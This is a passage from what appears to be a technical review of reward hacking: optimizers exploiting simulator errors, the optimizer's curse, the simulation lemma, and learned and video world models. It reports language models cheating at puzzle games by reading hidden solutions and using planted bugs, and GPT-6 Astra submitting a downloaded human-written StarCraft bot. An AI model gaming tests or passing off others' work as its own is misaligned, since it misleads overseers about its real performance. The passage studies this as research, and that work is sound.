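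Only five games had a planted bug, so each model's rate comes from about 25 runs, and the difference between 36 and 40 percent is a single run. The program flags any model that reads a hidden solution, even one that opens every file just to see what is there. It counts the bug only when a model uses it in play, so the bug rate is better evidence of deliberate use.

In separate experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models then cheated more often. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under pressure.

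Memory had a larger effect. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The models formed this habit from the record of earlier games, without the network changes through which Q\*bert agents acquire such a habit.

### The copied StarCraft bot

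A language model with access to the internet can also find ways to win that don't involve the game's mechanics. StarSkirmish is a contest in which language models write bots that play StarCraft: Brood War against each other and against bots written by people. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), each model has an hour to write a bot in C++, and the bot must play as the Protoss, one of the game's three species.

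OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one of the two top-ranked entrants in a StarCraft bot contest, but it had struggled all day against Claude and Pluto, a human-written bot. It then downloaded the code of another bot, Stardust, and entered that in the contest. Stardust is a Protoss bot that a human programmer wrote in 2020, and it was among the best of its time. Lausson (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra devait créer un bot StarCraft*, dates this to October 2, 2026. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, restored an earlier version of the model's code, removed what he considered contaminated, and let the model continue. A few hours later, he reported that the repaired bot could beat top entrants.

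The headline of Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, attributes the switch to frustration. A simpler explanation is that the model had to produce a winning bot and a strong one was available for download. The news reports quote no written rule against copying, but a contest between model-written bots makes little sense if a model can submit someone else's.

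GPT-6 Astra copied Stardust, a bot that wins at StarCraft by building, gathering and fighting as the game's designers intended. GPT-6 Astra therefore used no unintended mechanic, and fixing every bug in StarCraft would have left the copied bot just as useful.

### What each kind of search can reach

Random exploration mostly finds glitches that are close to ordinary play and soon lead to reward. A StarCraft II unit can leave the controlled area just by walking, and the Q\*bert agent only had to finish one level and keep jumping. More training uncovers glitches that are harder to reach, such as box surfing, which the hide-and-seek agents discovered after hundreds of millions of games. But the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of exact actions required before the first reward.

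Prior knowledge shortens this search by making some sequences of actions much more likely than others. Motif's agent could reach a trick thousands of turns into the game because it had learned to survive. Experience with human play probably helped the Minecraft agent in a similar way, since the agent already knew how to use the recipe book when it came across the phantom items. The same kind of knowledge can also lead an agent away from a glitch, as it did for the model that had studied the opening minutes of Minecraft.

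The number of actions needed to trigger a fault matters much less to someone reading the source code. A fault that takes 25 exact button presses to trigger may be visible in a single line. But a game's source code does not show errors in the emulator that runs it, such as QuickNES skipping an instruction that stops a real console. Some errors also don't look like mistakes. The two lines of explicit Euler integration are a textbook method, and a reader will notice the extra energy only by working out what happens over many steps. An evolutionary search can find that energy without any analysis of the code.

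## Why stronger optimization finds simulator errors

An optimizer can find simulator errors without looking for them because it keeps the policies with the highest scores. A policy can score highly because it is good or because a simulator error inflates its score. The more policies the optimizer tries, the more extreme the inflated scores it comes across.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a simulator's score for each policy is the policy's true value (its average performance on the real system) plus an error. If the errors average zero, the score of a policy picked at random is right on average, but the best score tends to be too high because a positive error helps a policy come first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

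The effect is easiest to see when all policies are equally good, because luck alone then determines the winner. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best score among 3 policies is too high by 0.85 on average. The average excess rises to about 1.5 with 10 policies, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

True values usually differ, and a policy that is clearly better can win without luck. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average excess falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, and to 0.07 when it is three. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.

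When true values also follow a bell curve, a simple formula separates skill from luck. Let μ be the mean true value, s the standard deviation of the true values, and e that of the errors. A policy with score x then has an expected true value of

μ + h²·(x − μ), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, h² is one half, so on average half of any lead over the mean score is error. With both equal to 1, the best of 10 policies scores about 2.2 above the mean, of which 1.1 is real, and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 above it, of which 2.3 is real. The score of the best policy is more inflated in the larger search, but the policy is also better. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes this as a benign case because true values keep rising with the score, although the score becomes a weaker guide to which of the top scorers is best.

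Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. With 16 test questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

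More test questions help in this experiment because its errors come from the choice of questions. Errors in a simulator's physics do not average out this way. A deterministic simulator gives a twitching swimmer the same extra energy every time, so a thousand repeat tests produce the same wrong score. Refitting a learned model may not help much either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines prediction models used both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. With one type of model, versions refitted on resampled data overstated the benefit as much as the original did.

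### Rare, large errors

Errors with the same standard deviation can do very different amounts of harm. For example, two simulators might both have errors with a standard deviation of 1. In the first, every policy's error follows a bell curve. In the second, one policy in 2,000 scores about 32 points too high, another one in 2,000 scores about 32 points too low, and all other scores are exact. In both, the policies' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average true value of the winning policy.

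| Policies tried | Bell-curve errors | Rare, large errors | Chance of trying an overrated policy in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 99% |

The second simulator is better for a short search because almost all its scores are exact. After 10,000 tries, though, the search has almost certainly tested an overrated policy, and it will select that policy however poor it really is. The selected policy is then worse on average than one selected after 10 tries. An engineer who checked 100 random policies against reality would most likely find no error.

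Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds by mathematical analysis that this effect is weak if the difference between the measure and the goal follows a bell curve. If very large differences are much more common than a bell curve predicts, further optimization can make the true result worse. Glitches resemble the second case more than the first because they are rare but can cause very large errors. The half-cheetah's cartwheel, for example, was hard to discover and scored far more than running.

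Moderate errors can also be harmful if they occur mainly in poor or mediocre policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1, and errors, with a standard deviation of 2, occur only in policies with a true value between −1 and 1. Reaching a score of 10 without error requires a policy ten standard deviations above average. A mediocre policy can reach the same score with an error of about 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations and far more likely. Almost every policy with a very high score is therefore mediocre. Physics engines may well have such errors, because their errors grow with violent twitching and deep contact, which are seldom useful to a real robot.

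### How small errors add up

A policy's score usually comes from many time steps, so an error too small to notice in one step can become large in the total. Researchers commonly define the value of a policy as the average, over many runs, of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

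Total variation measures the simulator's error in a single step. It is the largest difference between any outcome's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. If a real robot slips once in 1,000 steps and the simulated one never does, but they otherwise behave alike, the total variation is 0.001.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, bounds how much such errors can change a policy's value. The version used here is derived by replacing the steps of a real-world run with simulator steps, one at a time. It assumes that the rewards are correct and that the total variation at each step is at most δ.

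Replacing the first step changes where the policy ends up with a probability of at most δ. If it does end up somewhere else, its later rewards can change by at most γ/(1 − γ), which is all it could earn after the first step. The replacement therefore changes the value by at most δ·γ/(1 − γ). Replacing the second step changes it by at most γ times as much, the third by γ² times as much, and so on. The sum is

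δ·γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ·γ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.001 × 0.99/0.0001 = 9.9, so a difference of one in a thousand per step can change the value by almost 10 points out of 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a longer horizon adds steps where the simulator can be wrong and increases the future reward each error can affect.

The bound is slightly too high. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the exact worst case is

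1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 9.0 here. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. If it never falls in the simulator, its value there is 100. If the real robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step, its value is 91. The older bound is higher because it ignores the fact that a robot that has already fallen can't fall again. At an error of 0.02 per step the older bound is 198, which is more than the whole range of possible values, while the exact worst case is about 66.

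These figures apply to a single policy run in both the simulator and reality. The gap can be twice as large when an optimizer uses the simulator to choose between policies. The simulated score may be up to 9.9 points too low for the best real-world policy and up to 9.9 points too high for another. If the second policy scores higher in the simulator, the optimizer chooses it, even though it may be up to 19.8 points worse in reality.

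Total variation suits random faults better than the small, steady errors of a physics engine. If a deterministic engine puts a ball at 1.000 metres when the real ball is at 1.001, the two outcomes always differ, so the total variation is 1 and the bound is useless. For this reason, Dann, Mansour and Mohri often prefer measures that account for the distance between outcomes (*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, 2026).

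### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

The lemma covers every policy only if the simulator's error is small at every state that any policy might reach. Kearns and Singh's original version explicitly requires the simulator to be accurate about every transition from every state. Their learning algorithm relies on its model of a state only after it has tried each action there many times. When it plans how to earn rewards, it replaces all other states with a single state that has no reward and no exit, so the plan cannot exploit errors about those states.

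Ordinary tests of a simulator measure its average accuracy on recorded data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that also uses an average, but over the states the policy visits in the simulator, which can be very different from the recorded ones. Suppose a simulator is always wrong at one state and exact everywhere else, and that state appears once in 10,000 recorded steps. The average error is 0.0001 on the recording but 0.1 for a policy that returns to the state every ten steps.

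In a lecture on reinforcement learning, Jamieson states the lemma as an exact equation, making it clearer which errors matter. An error's effect depends on how much it changes the true value of the next state and how often the policy encounters it in the simulator. Confusing two equally good states has no effect, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But an optimizer favours policies whose errors mostly raise the score, so those errors tend not to cancel out.

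Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy that produces the largest simulator error is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of that error at each step. They use this result to train simulators against such policies. A learning algorithm therefore needs no special ability to find errors. If an error raises the ordinary score, the algorithm can learn to reach it as it would any other rewarding behaviour.

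Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that short-term accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Training the network to predict one step at a time made it more accurate one step ahead than training it on sequences of its own predictions, but made its error 2.6 times as large after 100 steps (2 seconds). Singh also trained 18 copies of the published network further. All 18 predicted motion more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked.

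Singh evaluated the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model instead of on the robot, and the policies may have failed because they learned poorly rather than because they exploited an error. The experiment still shows that an engineer choosing a simulator by average accuracy could easily have chosen one of the 13.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the optimizer's curse into a quantity that engineers can estimate. They assume that nobody knows the exact mass, friction and delays of the real robot, only a range of plausible settings. Training uses n settings drawn at random from this range. The simulation optimization bias is

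(average best score on n random settings) − (best possible average score over all settings)

The bias is never negative. On any sample of settings, the best score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best over the whole range. Averaged over many samples, the best score is therefore at least as high as that policy's true value.

The bias shrinks as the controller is trained on more friction values. Suppose the real friction is either 1 or −1 on some scale, with equal probability, and a controller with parameter θ scores −(θ − friction)². The best choice on average is θ = 0, which always scores −1. An engineer who trains on a single random friction value matches θ to it and gets a perfect training score of 0. That is 1 higher than the best possible average, so the bias is 1. On the real robot, this controller scores 0 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of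 −2. With n random friction values, the bias is 1/n.

In practice the best possible average is unknown, so Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a trained policy falls short of it. They first train a candidate policy on one random set of simulators, then train several reference policies, each on a fresh set. They run the candidate in each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and noise, and record how much worse it does than the reference policy. On average this exaggerates the candidate's shortfall, because each reference policy was trained on the simulators used for the comparison. In the friction example with n = 1, the measured shortfall averages 2 and the true one is 1, and the difference is the simulation optimization bias.

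If the upper limit of the estimated shortfall is too high, the program repeats the process with more simulators. Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator setting failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on randomized settings worked in most cases.

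The estimate assumes that the real machine behaves like one of the random settings, which Muratore and colleagues say nobody can guarantee. The estimate also can't reveal an error that all the simulators share. If they all use explicit Euler integration, for example, the reference policies can exploit the same false energy as the candidate, and the measured shortfall may be close to zero. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, also describes a measure that can reveal a shared error by comparing policies' scores in simulation with their scores on the real system, which requires testing them there.

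### Evidence from stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flaws in their rewards more. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid, then scored them with a second reward that represented the real goal. They varied the agents' ability by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the real goal. In four of those cases, performance fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

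In one traffic task, cars have to merge onto a highway. The real goal is a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so those cars never finished their journeys. This let highway traffic flow faster, and because most cars were on the highway, average speed rose.

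Pan and colleagues also varied ability in other ways, such as training time. In a Riverraid task whose reward underpenalized jerky flying, longer training at first improved both the reward and performance on the real goal, but then kept raising the reward while performance on the real goal fell. Similarly, in the rare-error example, the winner among 100 policies was better than the winner among 10,000. Across the runs of a given agent in Pan and colleagues' study, the flawed reward and the real goal were usually positively correlated, even when training on the flawed reward had done harm.

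Most of this evidence concerns flawed scores, not simulator errors, but an optimizer responds to both in the same way because it receives only the final number. One result, from another Riverraid task, does involve a simulator error. The agent had to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they earned a high reward without flying. Pan and colleagues do not attribute this exploit to the larger networks, which usually flew more skilfully and scored better on the real goal in this task.

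Later studies of language models that write code give mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports an abrupt onset. In its test environment, models began to exploit the flawed grader only above a certain size, and only once they could measurably predict what the grader would accept. *SpecBench* (2026) finds the opposite trend. Almost all models did very well on the tests they could see, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. The gap was smaller for stronger models but remained even for the strongest.

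How much reward a model gets for solving problems properly probably explains much of the disagreement. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that stopped exploiting a flaw during training, solved problems properly for a while, and then returned to the exploit. On easier problems, one model kept solving them properly, but another, which solved fewer, still returned to the exploit. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward training, both models returned to it sooner.

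A stronger model can therefore be less likely to cheat if legitimate solutions score as high as the exploit. This is possible with software tests, since a correct program passes them all, but not when a simulator error scores higher than any legitimate behaviour could. For example, if a simulated swimmer moves faster by twitching than with any realistic stroke, learning a better stroke won't stop it from twitching.

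Pan and colleagues warned that abrupt changes give little notice, so extrapolating from weaker agents can miss them. *SimHack* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using earlier training runs to predict when a new run will start to exploit its reward. The predictions held up across changes in model size and learning rate, but the method is more reliable for ranking training plans by risk than for predicting the exact course of a run.

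A strong search does not always find an error. The optimizer's curse assumes that the search tries the overrated policy, and the simulation lemma gives only an upper limit on the loss an error could cause. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps may never reach a glitch if all the steps toward it lower the score, as with the half-cheetah agents whose search kept undoing their falls. Chance matters too, as with the single Q\*bert agent that found the blinking platforms.

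## Policies that exploit learned simulators

When an agent exploits an error in a physics engine, engineers can usually trace the error to a rule in the code and change it, as Cheney's team did with the rule that set the time step. A learned simulator has no such rules. It is a neural network that engineers train on recorded states and actions from a game or machine, until it predicts the next state from the current state and action. To run the simulator, they feed each predicted state back into the network with the next action. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

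The network is most accurate in situations that the recordings cover well. Suppose they contain 10,000 steps of a robot walking and none of it lying on its side. The network still predicts what happens next to a robot on its side, but that prediction was never checked during training. If it is wrong, it is hard to fix because no single line of code is at fault. The prediction depends on perhaps a million numbers, most of which also contribute to good predictions elsewhere, so changing them can make those predictions worse.

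Optimization leads policies into situations that the recordings cover poorly. The recordings show how the system behaved under whoever controlled it at the time, while the policy is trained to find behaviour that scores better. Dharna and colleagues write that a learned simulator's blind spots become "new laws of physics" for the agent.

### The Doom model whose monsters held their fire

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of *Take Cover*, a scenario in the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

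Two networks were first trained on recordings of 10,000 games played at random. A vision network compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A memory network took these numbers and the player's action, and predicted the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It also kept a hidden state, a list of numbers that carried information from earlier frames.

The third network, the controller, chose the player's actions with a single linear formula,

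a = W·[z, h]

where z is the compressed frame, h is the hidden state and W contains 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the weights that kept the player alive longest in the memory network's version of Doom.

In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. The memory network had learned only which frames tend to follow which, and did not even keep the number of monsters right. Its monsters and fireballs existed only as patterns in the hidden state, which changes with every action the player takes. The controller needed only about a thousand weights to exploit this, while the simulator's two networks had about six million.

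Ha and Schmidhuber attribute part of the problem to the controller's access to the hidden state. In the real game, the hidden state only summarizes what the agent has seen, but in the learned game it is the game's entire memory. The controller could therefore use information hidden from a normal player, as makers of tool-assisted speedruns do when they watch a console's memory. Removing this access would probably make exploits harder to find, but it would also remove useful information. In a separate car-racing task, controllers averaged 906 points with the hidden state and 632 without it.

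Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. The memory network predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and the simulator picks one at random using those probabilities. A temperature setting, τ, changes the probabilities, usually by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a 1 percent chance that a monster fires on a given step. Raising τ from 1 to 1.15 increases that chance to about 1.8 percent. Lowering τ to 0.5 reduces it to about 1 in 9,800, so most games of 2,100 steps would pass without a shot.

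The table shows average survival in time steps, with the standard deviation, for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | In the learned game | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful for the real game, where a player who acts at random survives 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made the hidden state harder to steer. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the original, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. The controller trained at 1.30 survived for less time but more consistently.

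Ha and Schmidhuber had to test each controller in the real game to find the best temperature, because scores in the learned game were highest where the controller did worst in reality. Raising the temperature can't restore an event to which the network assigns zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

### Missing falls in the ANYmal D simulator

The recording used in Singh's audit of a simulator for ANYmal D, the four-legged robot, contained no failures, whereas random play gave the Doom model thousands of examples of dying. The audit examined the Robotic World Model, a published network that takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts its next state. Each state consists of 45 numbers, including the body's speed and the angle of each joint. A second network predicts foot contacts and falls. During policy training, 4,096 simulated robots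 each run for 100 steps, or 2 seconds, between updates.

The developers had released one trained copy of the network and a recording of 200 seconds of walking. Singh rebuilt the network, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new copies on eight of the recording's ten episodes. The rebuilt simulators predicted the other two episodes accurately.

Singh tested policies in the hand-built MuJoCo model, where the developers' own walking policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80, although they had earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in their own simulators. A policy trained in the released network earned a reward of 2.1 there but fell in only 10 percent of the MuJoCo episodes.

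In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. The network that predicts falls had been trained on data that contained no falls. Even when Singh gave these simulators the robot's true motion up to a fifth of a second before a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases.

The missing falls don't fully explain the failure. The released network also missed all eight falls that Singh checked from the policy trained in it, yet that policy usually stayed upright. The failed policies also strayed further from the recorded motion. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. The training program also commanded many speeds and turning rates that the recording did not cover. Only about 13 percent of its commands were close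 to a recorded one.

The rebuilt simulators learned from about 8,000 recorded steps, while the developers report using 6 million, so the audit is better evidence about training on little data than about the method at full scale. The test also used a different physics engine from the recording, and some of the falls could reflect differences between the two. But the developers' policy walked in Singh's MuJoCo model, so these differences are unlikely to explain 80 falls out of 80.

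### Robots and game agents trained in generated video

Many newer learned simulators generate video. Engineers further train a large video generator on recordings of a robot so that it predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when such simulators learn from human demonstrations, their most common error is "hallucinated success", in which the video shows the robot completing a task even though the same actions would fail in reality. Demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a network trained on them learns little about missed grasps and slips, just as the network trained on the ANYmal D recording learned nothing about falls.

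Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of recordings in which a robot arm played with objects on a table, sometimes overnight without supervision. One AI model suggested tasks and another attempted them, often badly. The researchers compared 18 policies in a simulator learned from these recordings and on the real arm, and the success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.88. Training policies inside this simulator improved real success rates by up to 65 percent.

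In the simulator built from demonstrations, some policies learned actions that made no sense but produced videos of success. Some runs lowered the success rate on the real arm, but Yin and colleagues write that the policies often still transferred well. They suggest that training also taught these policies something useful, and that the false situations they had adapted to never came up in reality. Long training was riskier, because it could keep improving results in the simulator while real performance declined. Yin and colleagues also found that random variation in the generated video made policies more robust, as it had in Doom. Each tested policy had only 20 trials on the real arm, so small differences between policies could be due to chance.

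In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed that the success rate in their video simulator kept rising during training while the rate in the test environment lagged behind. The test environment was LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks that itself runs in simulation. Their method combines several remedies, and a version without one of them also worked on physical robots. Average success over three tasks rose from 51 to 80 percent on one arm and from 16 to 29 percent on a less precise one. A video simulator can therefore be useful for training even if policies can exploit it.

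Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a general world model. The researchers used generated cities for training and natural landscapes for testing. The agent improved on nearly all the training tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, often by 25 points or more. These gains were measured in generated worlds, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent relied on simulator errors. A generated candy store also has no original for comparison, so a strange event there counts as a simulator error only if the agent is meant to use the same skill elsewhere.

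### Penalties for uncertainty

A common defence is to train several networks on the same recordings and see where they disagree. They tend to agree in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. If r is the ordinary reward at a step and u is the disagreement, the policy trains on

r − β·u

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, the networks can share most of their structure and differ only in their final layers. The released ANYmal D network has five such final layers.

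Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well but underestimated their size. After 100 steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90. But the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. The disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 42 after 368 steps, so a penalty strong enough for short rollouts may be far too weak for long ones.

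The penalty can also be too strong. If walking earns 1 point per step and β is 1, a disagreement of 0.5 leaves a gain of half a point per step. A disagreement of 1.5 leaves a loss of half a point per step, so the best policy is to end the episode immediately. Singh saw this in a simulator trained from scratch on 6 million steps of physics data. Over 2,000 updates, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh traced some of this simulator's problems to mistakes in its training, including poor scaling of the robot's measurements, but the result shows that a policy can exploit the penalty instead of the physics.

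Singh also added five final layers and the penalty to a simulator rebuilt from the original short recording. Two policies were trained there; one stood still and the other fell in every physics episode. The penalty discouraged unfamiliar motion, which a policy can avoid by standing still, but it could not supply the missing knowledge of how to recover from a stumble.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same errors, and then they disagree little where a policy can exploit those errors. For video simulators, *HaWMPO* (2026) instead scores how badly a stretch of generated video has departed from reality and reduces the reward for the worst stretches. A policy could still benefit from errors that the scoring model misses. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends updating a policy only where the simulator has enough supporting data, but warns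 that passing such a check does not establish that the policy does better in reality.

### Shorter rollouts and new recordings

A learned simulator builds on its own predictions, so small errors can grow quickly. One of Singh's simulators had an average error of 0.10 after one step, 0.39 after 100 and 5.9 after 368, where 1 is the typical spread of the data. The simulation lemma's bound on the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns also grows with the horizon. One solution is to start many short rollouts from recorded states instead of running a few long ones.

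Short rollouts can miss later consequences. If a robot's stride leads to a fall after three seconds, a two-second rollout ends before the fall, so the stride can still score well. A value estimate for the final state then has to account for what happens afterward, and that estimate can also be wrong. A short rollout also gives little protection against simulator errors if it starts in a state the simulator already models inaccurately.

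To reduce the first problem, Jiang and colleagues began some rollouts just before decisive moments, especially in situations where the current policy had failed. The simulator then had to predict only the grasp, for example, and not the long approach to the object. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 79.7 to 82.5 percent.

As another remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent plays the real game, the new recordings are used to improve the simulator, and the agent trains further in the improved simulator. One round was enough for their own tasks.

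Jiang and colleagues tested whether recordings of an improved policy help more than the same number of extra recordings of the starting policy. With 1,500 recordings of the starting policy, training in the simulator produced a success rate of 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more recordings of that policy raised the rate to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 recordings of the policy after a first stage of training raised it to 82.5 percent. Recordings of the improved policy were more useful because they showed the situations it now got into, including ones where the simulator had predicted better results than actually occurred.

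This means running a flawed policy on the real system, perhaps many times, because each round corrects only the errors that the latest policy reached. Jiang and colleagues skipped this step on their physical robots to save effort, and instead recorded several versions of the starting policy. Retraining can also damage the network, as happened with the 13 further-trained copies of the released ANYmal D network whose policies failed. At the original learning rate, the network no longer produced policies that walked after 20 updates with new data from the MuJoCo model.

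### Training against an adversary

Dann and colleagues make the search for errors part of the training. They look for the simulator that minimizes

the largest value, over all policies, of |real score − simulated score|

A simulator that did well by this standard would leave little for any policy to exploit. Computing the largest value directly is impractical because it would require testing every policy in reality. The algorithm instead trains a critic, a network that estimates how much real next states differ from simulated ones. An adversary policy acts in the real environment and earns reward for reaching states where the critic's estimate is large. The simulator then trains on the data the adversary collects, and the cycle repeats.

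In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it off course. Randomly collected data included too little from the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind incorrectly. The critic located the error in the gap, later rounds collected data there, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

Dann and colleagues also tested the method on five control tasks whose initial data contained few difficult situations, such as ground contacts. The method reduced prediction errors in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult ones fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The conventional simulator trained only on the initial data, so some of the advantage probably comes from the extra recordings rather than the adversarial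 training.

The hardest test was to train new policies entirely in the finished simulators. Policies trained in the adversarial simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Policies trained in conventional simulators, whose data came from a policy that only pursued the task's reward, failed on three. The two methods differed in both data and training objective, so this test does not separate the two effects either. The "real" environment was again a physics simulation.

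The adversary searches for any large error that the critic can detect, whether or not a policy could exploit it. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on local errors can waste effort on states no useful policy would visit. Their guarantee also requires that no policy of interest visit any situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data. The permitted gap between real and simulated scores grows in proportion to this coverage factor κ. If the data leave out a situation that a policy can reach, no finite κ is large enough and the guarantee provides no bound.

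Each simulator in the policy test used a million steps of data from the "real" environment. Collecting that much data on a single ANYmal D, at 50 steps per second, would take about five and a half hours, during which the adversary would steer the robot toward the motions the simulator predicts worst.

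## Simulator fidelity and transfer to real robots

A policy usually performs worse on a physical robot than in the simulator where it was trained, and roboticists call this loss the reality gap.

A policy can fail on a real robot because it exploited a simulator error, and longer training may then make the failure worse. It can also fail without exploiting anything, because the robot encounters conditions that the simulator left out, such as glare on a camera lens. Engineers have to prevent the policy from increasing its reward by exploiting the error in the first case, and train it on the missing conditions in the second.

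Evolution exploited both missing and excess noise in experiments by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (*Noise and The Reality Gap*, 1995) with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. In a simulator without noise, one controller always turned the robot exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the arena forever without hitting anything. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this circuit and ran into objects because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

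Another controller evolved in a simulator with twice the real amount of noise. It steered toward a lamp using two light sensors, each of which drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings were too weak to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator, the extra noise sometimes made both readings strong enough, and the robot moved forward. Without the extra noise, the real Khepera jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

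It can be hard to say whether a policy exploited an error or only met something new. Suppose a robot's joint is away from its target, and at each step a controller moves it by g times the error it measures. Without delay, the new error is (1 − g) times the old one, so g = 1 is best and removes the error in one step. If each measurement arrives one step late, then

new error = current error − g × previous error

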